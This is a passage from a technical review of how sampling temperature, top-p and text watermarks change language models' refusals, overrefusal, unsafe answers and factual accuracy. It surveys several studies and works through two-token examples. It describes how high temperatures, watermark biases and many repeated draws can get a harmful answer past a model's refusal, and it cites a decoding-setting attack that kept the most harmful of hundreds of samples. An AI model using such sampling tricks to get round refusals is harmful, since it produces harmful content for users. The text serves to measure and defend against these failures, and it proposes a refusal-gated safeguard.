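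| 0.7 | 260 to 1 | 0.4% | 0% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 49 to 1 | 2.0% | 0% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 13 to 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 51% |
| 2.0 | 7 to 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 74% |

The last column matters when someone can ask again, by pressing a "regenerate" button or running a script, and when a system generates many attempts and picks one. It is calculated for a single prompt. Across a set of prompts, the result also depends on how the failures are distributed. If a model complies 10% of the time on every prompt, ten draws per prompt produce at least one compliance on 65% of prompts. If it always complies on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the average rate is the same, but only 10% of prompts produce a compliance.

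### Refusals lost at high temperature

Howard and colleagues measured the loss on seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, from JailbreakBench, XSTest and the larger WildJailbreak collection. For each model, they found the prompts it refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten answers to each of those prompts at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and counted how many a majority of three judge models still rated as coherent refusals. Six models kept their default cutoffs, but Llama used p-less sampling because its defaults produced gibberish.

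At T = 2.0, the models kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. The lowest figure was 84.0% (Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak) and the highest was 97.9% (Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench). Averaging the published results for the lower temperatures in the same way gives 96.8% at T = 1.0 and 95.1% at T = 1.5.

Repeated sampling exposed more failures. The table shows the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten sampled answers. The last column shows the results with the researchers' proposed safeguard.

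| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 2.0 with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

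Every non-refusal in this table had already passed a fluency check. Howard and colleagues screened out gibberish with a detector that relies partly on average token loss, the measure behind perplexity. One of its rules rejects an answer if any stretch of 32 tokens averages 9 nats or more under DistilGPT-2, a small older model.

On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, coherent non-refusals rose from 4.3% of samples at T = 1.0 to 6.2% at T = 2.0, far less than the sixfold increase in the two-token example. The model's default cutoffs, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, probably account for part of this difference. The model also often refuses even after an unusual opening. On harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 24% of its samples at T = 2.0 no longer began with a recognized refusal phrase, yet it kept about 93% of its refusals. The failures are concentrated on certain prompts.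 If every prompt had a 6.2% failure rate, ten samples per prompt would include at least one failure on 47% of prompts, but the measured figure was 25%.

The change in wording can mislead evaluators who count refusals by looking for stock phrases. Among the same Qwen samples, refusals with a standard opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3% between T = 1.0 and T = 2.0. An automatic search for those openings would have shown a sharp drop in refusals, although the model had mostly switched to phrases such as "I would advise against".

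Some of the refusals lost at higher temperatures are wrongful refusals of harmless prompts. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% at T = 2.0, while its refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts fell from 85.0% to 78.6%. Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate on the harmful prompts fell from 88.3% to 78.7%, but much of that drop may be due to gibberish, which made up as much as 7.2% of the model's output on WildJailbreak.

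The judges probably missed some failures. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, and their majority label matched the judges' on 45. The judges labelled the other five as refusals, but the majority of the researchers didn't. The answers also stopped at 128 tokens, which excluded any harmful content that would have come later. On prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, the judges found harmful content in only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at T = 2.0. The main risk of a high temperature therefore seems to be lost refusals, rather than harmless answers turning harmful.

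### Checking the greedy answer first

The safeguard, refusal-gated decoding, starts every answer greedily and checks after each token whether the text still matches a known refusal opening. If the text stops matching, the decoder discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the decoder finishes and returns the greedy refusal. Because the decoder never builds on the discarded tokens, the new answer has the same distribution it would have had without the check.

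With this check, the models kept 98.3% of their greedy refusals at T = 2.0, up from 91.9%. The median delay for requests that the models didn't refuse rose by only between 2.2% and 4.3%, because a few tokens are usually enough to rule out a refusal. The remaining losses come mostly from refusals whose openings weren't on the list. The list missed a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, but the model refused most of those prompts again when sampled, so its final loss was 4.3%.

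The check can't make the model refuse a harmful prompt that it answers under greedy decoding, and it also preserves wrongful refusals. With the check, Gemma-4-E4B answered 68.5% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, 8.1 percentage points less than under ordinary sampling at the same temperature. An operator would have to decide whether the extra safety is worth the extra overrefusal.

### Flips at ordinary temperatures

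Most services run at temperatures much lower than 2.0. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists defaults of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 for three open models. Larsen (2026) covered most of this range in *The Instability of Safety*, which tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Larsen ran each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with no top-p or top-k cutoff. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

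To measure how consistent a model is on one prompt, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index. If $n_c$ of the $N$ answers have label $c$, then

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

A prompt with 12 refusals, 5 partial answers and 3 compliant ones has an index of 12/20, or 0.6. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that always complied would get a perfect 1.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts had at least one decision flip among their 20 answers. Averaged over the models, the flip rate across five seeds rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1.0, and the mean index fell from 0.977 to 0.942. Yet the compliance rate was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become less coherent at that temperature, and so less useful for the harmful request.

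Many of these flips are between a refusal and a partial answer rather than full compliance, and counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some flips come from the hardware or the judge instead of the model. Small rounding differences on graphics processors can change even greedy output, and Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical greedy answers to only 17.6% of the prompts. Even when all five answers were identical, the judge sometimes labelled them differently, which accounts for at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at T = 0.

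In an older study, *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded that choosing greedy decoding over sampling at T = 0.7 had no significant effect on refusals. They tested six open models on 440 unsafe requests, once under each setting. Switching to greedy decoding changed the share of requests that a model fulfilled by between −3 and +5 percentage points, and four of the six models complied slightly more often.

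### Why the results differ

The range of temperatures explains part of the disagreement. In the two-token example, compliance is zero under greedy decoding and 0.4% at T = 0.7, a difference that 440 prompts would rarely reveal. Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average of 3.2% of greedy refusals lost at T = 1.0 and 8.1% at T = 2.0.

But range can't be the whole explanation, because Howard and colleagues and Larsen both tested Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.0 and got very different figures. Larsen found that the model's label flipped on 23.6% of prompts in five draws, while Howard and colleagues found that only 3.2% of its greedy refusals flipped in ten. Howard and colleagues used a cutoff, didn't count partial answers separately and started only from prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. Larsen's prompts included many requests for copyrighted text, which were by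 far the least stable.

Averaging across prompts can also hide a safety regression. A higher temperature moves the probabilities of complying and refusing closer together, so a model that usually complies with a request becomes less likely to. In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful prompts, the model complies 98% of the time on 20 prompts and refuses 99.99% of the time on the other 80. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers compliance on the 20 to 87.5% and raises it on the 80 from 0.01% to 1%. The average compliance rate falls from 19.6% to 18.3%, but the share of prompts with at least one compliance in ten draws rises from 20% to 28%.

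Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this pattern in two Llama 2 chat models, which are several years old. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they sampled 49 answers under each of 49 decoding settings. The average attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 draws rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. As the temperature rose, the success rate fell on many prompts and rose from near zero on others. An earlier attack that varied the decoding settings had a reported success rate of 89%, but it drew 392 answers per prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues attribute such results to combining varied output with many draws, rather than to the settings themselves.

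The changes that Howard and colleagues report also look smaller when averaged. The 8.1% loss at T = 2.0 counts only prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding but no longer refused when sampled. Some harmful prompts changed in the other direction, which offset part of the loss. Averaged over the seven models and three prompt collections, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by only 3.0 percentage points. For Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench, it was 95% under both greedy decoding and sampling at T = 2.0. A benchmark that reports a single average refusal rate, like that of Xie and colleagues, can miss many of these changes in individual prompts.

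Incoherent output probably matters less at ordinary temperatures. Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B at T = 1.0 on harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. Only 0.1% of the answers were degenerate or unclassifiable, although the model's sampling cutoffs helped keep that figure low. Larsen used no cutoff, so there may have been more gibberish, but the flattening of borderline prompts could lower the compliance rate even without gibberish. Screening Larsen's outputs for gibberish would help show whether it lowered the rate.

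At T = 2.0, the way incoherent text is scored can decide the result. Xie and colleagues count nonsense as a refusal because it doesn't help the user. By that rule, Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p would have a nearly perfect refusal rate, since almost everything it wrote was gibberish. A cutoff that made the text coherent would then appear to cause a safety regression when it had only revealed an existing one.

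The three studies are therefore compatible. Below T = 1, average refusal rates barely move while individual prompts flip more often. At T = 2.0, some models refuse so much less often that the average falls too. Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the newer ones in the Howard experiments were run with reasoning switched off.

### Changing top-p alone

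Few studies from 2025 or 2026 vary top-p while holding the temperature fixed, and these use small open models. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one setting at a time on two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts for which all five answers were safe fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that temperature had the strongest effect, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose sharply above T = 0.8. Raising top-p had a milder effect, most visible at very high values.

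A top-p cutoff should have a milder effect than a temperature change. It removes at most 1 − p of the probability at any position, so the total variation distance it causes there can't exceed 1 − p. At Anthropic's typical values of 0.99 and 0.999, the cutoff can change the probability of a refusal at the first token by at most 1 and 0.1 percentage points, respectively. Later positions can add to this, but changing the temperature has no such limit at any position.

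Unlikely responses still matter when a model is sampled many times. If removing the cutoff creates a 1% chance of compliance per draw, the chance of at least one compliant response is 5% with five draws and 47% with 64. This may be why Jiang and colleagues saw no significant effect with five answers per prompt, while *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), which drew 64, reports that failures increased with top-p.

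A low top-p doesn't always make a model safer, because the cutoff favours whatever the model was already likely to do. If the model complies with a particular request 96% of the time, a top-p of 0.95 removes the refusal and the model complies every time.

Top-p and temperature also reinforce each other, so testing each one alone can understate the effect of relaxing both. One of the models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* has a default temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Suppose a model with these defaults has only two possible openings for a certain request, and a 75% chance of refusing at T = 1. The default temperature raises that chance to 83%, the top-p cutoff then removes the compliant opening, and the model always refuses. If an operator sets both values to 1 to get more varied writing, the model complies a quarter of the time.

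## Watermarking, refusals and harmful answers

Unlike temperature and top-p, which treat equally probable tokens alike, a watermark uses a secret key to favour some of them over others, regardless of which ones begin a refusal. Some schemes make a refusal more likely on one prompt and less likely on another. Others keep every token's probability the same when averaged over keys. Verma and colleagues measured changes in refusals and unsafe answers under both kinds, even though the second kind should leave safety unchanged.

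### KGW adds a bias to green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues introduced the KGW watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each position, the decoder hashes the last h tokens with the secret key to get a seed for a random number generator. The generator colours a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The decoder then adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples as usual:

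$$u'_i = u_i + \delta \ \text{ if token } i \text{ is green}, \qquad u'_i = u_i \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Detection doesn't require the model. Anyone with the key can recompute the green list at each position and count the green tokens, s. About γn of the n tokens in an unmarked text should be green. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the z-score for the excess:

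$$z = \frac{s - \gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,n}}$$

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 80 has a z-score of 4.9, which is very unlikely to occur by chance.

The bias multiplies a green token's weight by $e^\delta$. Verma and colleagues' published examples use δ = 2, which multiplies the weight by 7.4. In the earlier two-token example, the odds of a refusal ("I") over a compliant answer ("Sure") are 49 to 1. If "I" is red and "Sure" is green, the odds fall to 49/7.4, or 6.6 to 1, and the model complies 13.1% of the time, slightly more often than when the temperature is doubled. If the colours are reversed, it complies 0.3% of the time, and if both tokens have the same colour, the rate stays at 2%.

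With γ = 0.25, each of the two mixed colourings has a probability of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. Average compliance over all colourings is 3.8%, nearly twice the original rate, because a colouring that favours compliance raises the rate far more than one that favours refusal lowers it. The same calculation applies to a harmless prompt that the model wrongly refuses 2% of the time.

Watermarking is much less likely to break very confident refusals. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* points out that the watermark is weak wherever the distribution has a large spike on one or a few tokens. If "I" has a probability of 0.9999, an unlucky colouring raises compliance from 0.01% to only 0.07%. Most of the damage should therefore occur on borderline prompts.

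In the unlucky case, the first token again adds only about 0.2% to the perplexity of a 200-token reply, and an evaluator would see any wider rise as a normal effect of the watermark.

### The Gumbel watermark replaces the sampler's randomness

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that leaves the logits alone. The decoder hashes the last h tokens with the key and uses the result to generate a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It converts each number into noise with a particular bell-like shape, called Gumbel noise, adds the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total:

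$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \big[\ln p_i - \ln(-\ln r_i)\big]$$

Suppose the key and context give "I" the number 0.10 and "Sure" the number 0.97. The noise is −0.83 for "I" and 3.49 for "Sure". Adding the log-probabilities, −0.02 and −3.91, gives totals of −0.85 and −0.42. "Sure" has the higher total, so the model outputs it and complies.

If the numbers are random, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability, a result known as the Gumbel-max trick. Averaged over keys, "Sure" is therefore chosen only 2% of the time, the same as without a watermark, which makes the scheme distortion-free.

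The detector recomputes each token's number $r$ and adds up $\ln(1/(1-r))$ over the text. In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text the average is higher, because tokens with high numbers are chosen more often. In this example, "Sure" contributes 3.5.

### What happened to four chat models

Verma and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.0, with no watermark and with each of the two schemes. They gave the models 3,819 harmful prompts from several collections, including 1,600 attack prompts from SAP200, and 680 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, another overrefusal test. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers to the harmful prompts were unsafe.

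The table shows the changes relative to the same model without a watermark, in percentage points where the paper gives a figure.

| Model | Overrefusal, KGW | Overrefusal, Gumbel | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2 | +43.5 | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | −7.0 | −9.1 | +1.2 with KGW, +3.9 with Gumbel |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Little change | Little change | More |
| Mistral-7B | Little change | Little change | More |

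Judged only on the harmful prompts, Phi-3-Mini would seem to have become safer. Verma and colleagues attribute most of this apparent gain to its higher refusal rate. They call this pattern guard amplification, in which the watermark makes an already cautious model refuse too much. In the opposite pattern, guard attenuation, the model gives more unsafe answers. Qwen2-7B became less safe but more helpful on harmless prompts, while Llama and Mistral, which rarely refused harmless prompts to begin with, only became less safe.

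The paper reports these changes with a plain percent sign, so it is unclear whether they are percentage points or relative increases. An increase of 43.5 percentage points, the Gumbel figure for Phi-3-Mini, would mean almost 300 more refusals among the 680 harmless prompts. A relative increase of 43.5% over the model's baseline, which the paper puts at roughly 100 refusals, would mean only about 44 more.

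The number of extra unsafe answers varied by topic. With KGW, unsafe answers from some models rose by up to about 200 on economic harm and 75 on malware. The published examples suggest that the opening words of an answer matter here too. Llama without a watermark declined a request for help with insider trading, but with KGW it began with "As a thought experiment" and went on to list steps.

Larger models had similar problems. Among three models with 14 to 27 billion parameters, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both watermarks, while Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious under KGW. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones did better with KGW but worse with Gumbel. The Gumbel result is odd because that scheme should preserve the model's behaviour.

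A weaker watermark does less damage but is harder to detect. Verma and colleagues varied the watermark's strength, δ, on Llama with 1,024 prompts and scored the answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores fell steadily as δ rose.

### Choosing the most fluent of several answers

If a watermarked model sometimes gives a bad answer, an operator can generate several answers and keep the best. Verma and colleagues tried choosing the best answer with a reward model and, separately, by lowest perplexity, an idea from an earlier watermark called WaterMax.

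Using a reward model to choose from two to four watermarked answers brought the rates of unsafe answers and overrefusal back to about the unwatermarked level, and often below it. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini's overrefusal got slightly worse under KGW. On Llama, choosing between two answers hardly affected the detectability of either watermark.

Choosing answers by perplexity did not reliably restore safety or reduce overrefusal. It did not improve reward scores under KGW, and under Gumbel it improved them only slightly, with the gain soon levelling off as the number of answers grew. For Qwen2-7B with KGW, the low-perplexity answers were safer than the unwatermarked ones, but the model overrefused more.

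The two-token example gives similar results. Suppose two answers are generated under the unlucky KGW colouring, where each has a 13.1% chance of compliance. Choosing between them with a perfect safety judge would give a harmful answer only if both complied, which happens 1.7% of the time. Perplexity is much less effective because a compliant opening adds just 0.02 nats to the mean loss of a 200-token answer. If that mean otherwise varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, as assumed earlier, the refusal has the lower perplexity in only 53% of pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. Choosing the answer with lower perplexity therefore reduces compliance only from 13.1% to 12.5%.

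The published results compare the best of several watermarked answers, as picked by the reward model, with a single unwatermarked answer, so they don't prove that the reward model reversed the watermark's effects. If rewards are normally distributed, the better of two answers scores 0.56 standard deviations higher than a single answer on average, with or without a watermark. An unwatermarked model with the same selection might have been even safer.

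Perplexity's failure as a selector also doesn't prove that it would fail as an alarm. Selection compares one system's answers to the same prompt, whereas an alarm compares the averages of two systems. If a watermark raised the perplexity of every answer by 10%, comparing the averages would reveal the change, even though perplexity would be useless for choosing among the answers.

*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarks on text models and image-reading models that answered medical exam questions. Perplexity rose with watermark strength on every model, but the rise didn't correlate with lower accuracy or worse reasoning. Perplexity could therefore indicate a strong watermark, but not how much it had harmed the answers. The study measured medical answers, so the result may not hold for refusals.

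Watermark developers have begun to account for this weakness, though not always by testing safety. *OpenStamp* (2026), which presents a watermark for open models, reports little change in perplexity but cites earlier work by Ajith and colleagues showing that perplexity doesn't reliably predict how much a watermark reduces performance. It also reports results on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of which tests refusals.

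### Why a distortion-free watermark might change safety

The Gumbel results are puzzling because being distortion-free applies to whole answers as well as single tokens. Let H(k) be the probability of a harmful answer under key k. If the probability of each complete answer y, averaged over keys, equals its original probability P(y), then for any fixed rule that labels each answer harmful (1) or not (0),

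$$\mathbb{E}_k[H(k)] = \sum_y P(y)\,\text{harmful}(y) = H_{\text{unwatermarked}}$$

The average harm and refusal rates can't change. If Verma and colleagues' results are correct, either at least one of the conditions behind the equation must have failed, or they must have used too few keys for the average to apply.

**One fixed key.** A service normally uses the same key for many answers. In the two-token case, the Gumbel rule picks "Sure" whenever its probability exceeds a threshold

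$$U = \frac{\ln r_{\text{Sure}}}{\ln r_{\text{Sure}} + \ln r_{\text{I}}}$$

Over random keys, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a token with a probability of 2% is chosen 2% of the time. But fixing the key and the context also fixes U. The numbers 0.10 and 0.97 give a U of 0.013, so in that context the model complies with every prompt on which "Sure" has a probability above 1.3%.

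This would average out if each prompt had its own context, but chat formats place the same few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. If the hash covers only those markers, every prompt has the same U at the first token. A model with a 2% chance of complying with each harmful prompt would then comply with none of them under 98% of keys and with all of them under the other 2%. The effect would be less extreme in practice, because probabilities differ between prompts and refusals depend on more than one token. Even so, thousands of prompts could amount to only a few independent tests.

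A fixed key could also explain why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise or fall together. If the key favours the tokens that open a refusal, the model refuses more prompts of both kinds, which is guard amplification. If it disfavours them, the model refuses fewer of both, as Qwen2-7B did. The same applies to KGW when all prompts share a green list at the start of the reply.

Each of the four models moved in the same general direction under both watermarks, which counts against this explanation. If the directions were independent coin tosses, all four models would do this only once in 16 times. Verma and colleagues suggest that watermarking exacerbates a tendency the model already has, as in Phi-3-Mini, which overrefused even without a watermark. But the direction isn't entirely stable, since Qwen2-7B with KGW changed direction when the researchers selected answers by perplexity.

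With 3,819 independent prompts per decoder, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most 1.1 percentage points. If the paper's figures are in percentage points, Qwen2-7B's increase of 1.2 under KGW could easily be chance, but its increase of 3.9 under Gumbel is more than three standard errors.

Shared contexts weaken that conclusion. In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that if any two of K answers to one prompt have a probability ρ of using the same pseudorandom numbers at the decisive token, the variance of the average is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times as large as for independent answers. The same reasoning applies roughly to different prompts with similar odds of refusal. For 3,819 prompts and a ρ of 1%, the variance would be 39 times as large and the standard error about six times as large, so an increase of 3.9 points would no longer be clearly distinguishable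 from chance.

When the last h tokens repeat an earlier sequence in the answer, a simple Gumbel decoder reuses the same pseudorandom numbers, so its choices are no longer independent and the distortion-free guarantee fails. The watermark in vLLM avoids this by using true randomness in these cases. The procedure that Verma and colleagues describe has no such step, and they note that the scheme is distortion-free only when h is large.

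Rieff and colleagues found that DipMark, another distortion-free watermark, led Phi-4-14B to give significantly more correct answers based on faulty reasoning when the key was fixed. They note that the distortion-free guarantee holds only on average over keys and without hash collisions, so the fixed key or hash collisions could be responsible. Repetition probably explains such damage in a long medical answer better than it explains lost refusals, because the first few tokens of a reply come before there is much text to repeat.

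**The modified sampler.** A standard Gumbel decoder gives the same answer every time for a fixed prompt and key, which makes it impossible to choose among several answers. Verma and colleagues therefore changed it. Their version computes the same totals, but exponentiates them and samples in proportion to the results instead of taking the maximum. With $G_i$ for the noise, the probability of token i becomes

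$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{G_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{G_j}}$$

This randomizes the choice twice and is no longer distortion-free. With two tokens, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.816 when averaged over the noise. In the refusal example, 0.98 becomes 0.938, so compliance rises from 2% to 6.2%. An earlier version of the paper describes different sampling weights, $r_i^{1/p_i}$, which would raise compliance only to about 2.7%.

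The experiments with several Gumbel answers clearly used the modified sampler, which Guo and colleagues describe as a relaxation for that purpose. It is less clear which sampler produced the single-answer results, including the table above. The researchers call that watermark "distortion-free" and describe the standard algorithm, but in their list of contributions they say they evaluated the modified method across the four models, and in describing their software they mention only KGW and the modified version.

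If the single-answer tests used the modified sampler, the results are much less puzzling, because flatter probabilities could explain extra unsafe answers from models that usually refuse. They explain Phi-3-Mini's results less well. With two candidate tokens, the modification changes a probability by at most about 0.08, so overrefusal could rise by 43.5 points only if the changes accumulated over many tokens. Qwen2-7B's overrefusal fell, whereas flattening would tend to raise it unless most of the model's wrongful refusals came from prompts that it nearly always refused.

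The first-token example summarizes the differences between the schemes:

| Decoder | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 2.0% |
| KGW, "I" red and "Sure" green | 13.1% |
| KGW, average over colourings | 3.8% |
| Standard Gumbel, average over keys | 2.0% |
| Standard Gumbel, one key and one context | 0% or 100% |
| Modified Gumbel, average over keys | 6.2% |

A fixed key seems the best explanation for the large changes in both directions, and the modified sampler may have added to the unsafe answers. Repeating the tests with many keys would help separate these effects. If the standard sampler is working correctly, refusal rates may vary widely between keys, but their average should match the unwatermarked model's rate. With the modified sampler, the average would still differ from that rate however many keys the researchers tried. The judge may also overstate harm in watermarked text.

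### Ten answers that are really one

Even a perfect distortion-free watermark can skew the results of a test that draws several answers to the same prompt. The usual guarantee covers only one answer per key, so ten answers generated with the same key may be less varied than ten ordinary samples.

Guo and colleagues measured how the Gumbel watermark in vLLM affects agreement among repeated answers. A watermarked deployment applies the watermark to every request unless it is turned off for that request. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B general-knowledge questions and drew ten short answers to each at T = 1. All ten answers were identical for 36% of the questions without a watermark and for 99.9% with the default watermark. Agreement among answers normally helps to predict whether the majority answer is correct, but under the watermark it did no better than chance.

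Longer answers vary more because vLLM switches to true randomness when a context repeats. On mathematics problems, all ten answers were identical only 8% of the time. But Guo and colleagues prove that, with a fixed key, the answers stay identical up to the first repeated context. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few tokens, so it may refuse in all ten draws or in none.

This could make a watermarked model look safer. In the two-token example, if all ten draws are copies of one answer, the chance of at least one compliant answer falls from 18% to 2%, averaged over keys. Decisions would also stop flipping between seeds. This does protect against someone who only presses "regenerate", but rewording the request changes the probabilities and may produce a different decision.

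The available remedies make the watermark harder to detect or only partly solve the problem. Giving each answer its own key makes the answers independent, but the detector then has to test every key. On mathematics answers in a structured format, this lowered the detection rate from 51.6% to 33.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another vLLM option switches randomly between two keys, but at its default setting it leaves 82% of the dependence between answers that share a context.

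### The evidence for SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini, works differently from both KGW and Gumbel. It draws candidate tokens and runs a tournament between them, in which a key and the preceding tokens determine which token wins. Rieff and colleagues class it as distortion-free when each match has two candidates, but other versions distort the distribution to make detection easier. In their tests, a distorting version more than doubled one model's rate of correct answers with faulty reasoning. The scheme samples without the watermark when a context recurs, but Guo and colleagues note that its developers configured this to work within single answers, because extending it across answers makes detection harder.

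Google DeepMind's published benchmarks, ratings and user feedback make a broad loss of quality unlikely, but they don't measure refusals of harmful requests separately. The distortion-free guarantee is better evidence about refusals, provided that the deployed version meets the guarantee's conditions and the average over keys represents the keys in use.

Desyatirikov (2026) reports in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic announced that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, but did not disclose its parameters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the watermark is distortion-free. They also can't directly measure its effect on refusals because, as Desyatirikov points out, they have no access to the same model without the watermark.

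## Fluent text that becomes less true

A decoding change can add factual errors that barely affect perplexity. Whether an answer is true can depend on a drug name, a number or a "not", and the model may assign the wrong word nearly the same probability as the right one. Scoring only the opening tokens would expose many lost refusals, because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses, but it would miss factual errors later in the text.

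### One wrong word in a medical answer

Rieff and colleagues found several errors in watermarked medical answers. One answer stated that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, increase how long certain channels in nerve cells stay open. Benzodiazepines actually increase how often the channels open, while barbiturates keep them open longer, so one wrong word gave benzodiazepines the mechanism of a different drug class. Another answer reversed a treatment preference, recommending beta-blockers over calcium channel blockers for patients with the lung disease COPD, in whom beta-blockers can constrict the airways.

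Suppose that a 200-token answer about benzodiazepines reaches the deciding word, and the model gives "frequency" a probability of 2/3 and "duration" 1/3. The rest of the answer is equally predictable after either word. "Frequency" costs −ln(2/3), or 0.405 nats, and "duration" costs −ln(1/3), or 1.099. The false answer's mean loss is higher by

$$\frac{1.099 - 0.405}{200} = 0.0035 \text{ nats}$$

A perplexity of 8 would rise to 8.03. In the earlier refusal example, the log-probability of "Sure" was 3.89 nats lower than that of "I", while "duration" is only 0.69 nats lower than "frequency". Even an evaluator who knew which token to score would get a much weaker signal here.

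Doubling the temperature lowers the odds of the right word from 2:1 to √2:1, so the error rate at this position rises from 33% to 41%. Averaged over many such answers, the extra errors add only 0.0003 nats to the mean loss.

The KGW watermark, which favours a pseudorandom "green" part of the vocabulary, can have a larger effect. The table shows how often the model writes the wrong word with the settings from the earlier example (δ = 2, γ = 0.25).

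| Probability of the right word | No watermark | Right word red, wrong word green | Right word green, wrong word red | Average over colourings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 33% | 79% | 6% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 45% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 7% | 0.1% | 2% |

When the model is unsure, the watermark often changes the word, but many of these changes correct errors. The average error rate rises more at 0.90, because the model has much more room to get worse than to improve. A watermark can therefore change many answers while lowering overall accuracy only slightly.

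Most long answers contain several words that could each make the answer false if wrong. If ten such words each have an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 18% of answers contain at least one error. At 4% per word, 34% do. In terms of Zhang and colleagues' bound, a factual answer's sensitivity is spread over every word that states a fact, rather than concentrated near the start.

### Both watermarks lower TruthfulQA scores

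Verma and colleagues also tested their four chat models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The models answered at T = 1.0 without a watermark, with the KGW watermark and with the Gumbel watermark. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with correct and incorrect reference answers and scored it from 0 (completely false or nonsensical) to 5 (completely true and precise). Both watermarks lowered the scores of all four models, and KGW lowered them more. Scores fell even on questions with many acceptable answers, such as the one about animals that can add numbers.

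Truthfulness fell on every model, whereas refusals rose on some and fell on others. For KGW, the table above suggests a reason: when a model is usually right, a random push causes more errors than it fixes. The Gumbel result is harder to explain, since a distortion-free watermark shouldn't change the average over keys. A fixed key is a weaker explanation here than it was for refusals, because the words that decide a fact follow different text in each question, so lucky and unlucky draws should largely cancel out. The modified Gumbel sampler is a better explanation, if Verma and colleagues used it for these scores, because it makes the right word less likely when that word was already probable.

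Some of the fall in scores could come from vague or incoherent answers rather than false ones, because this scale gives a true but imprecise answer 4 and nonsense 0.

Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B became much less truthful, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their unwatermarked scores. Yet in a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Verma and colleagues report a decline at every size. The two Qwen2.5-14B results are consistent if that model's decline was small.

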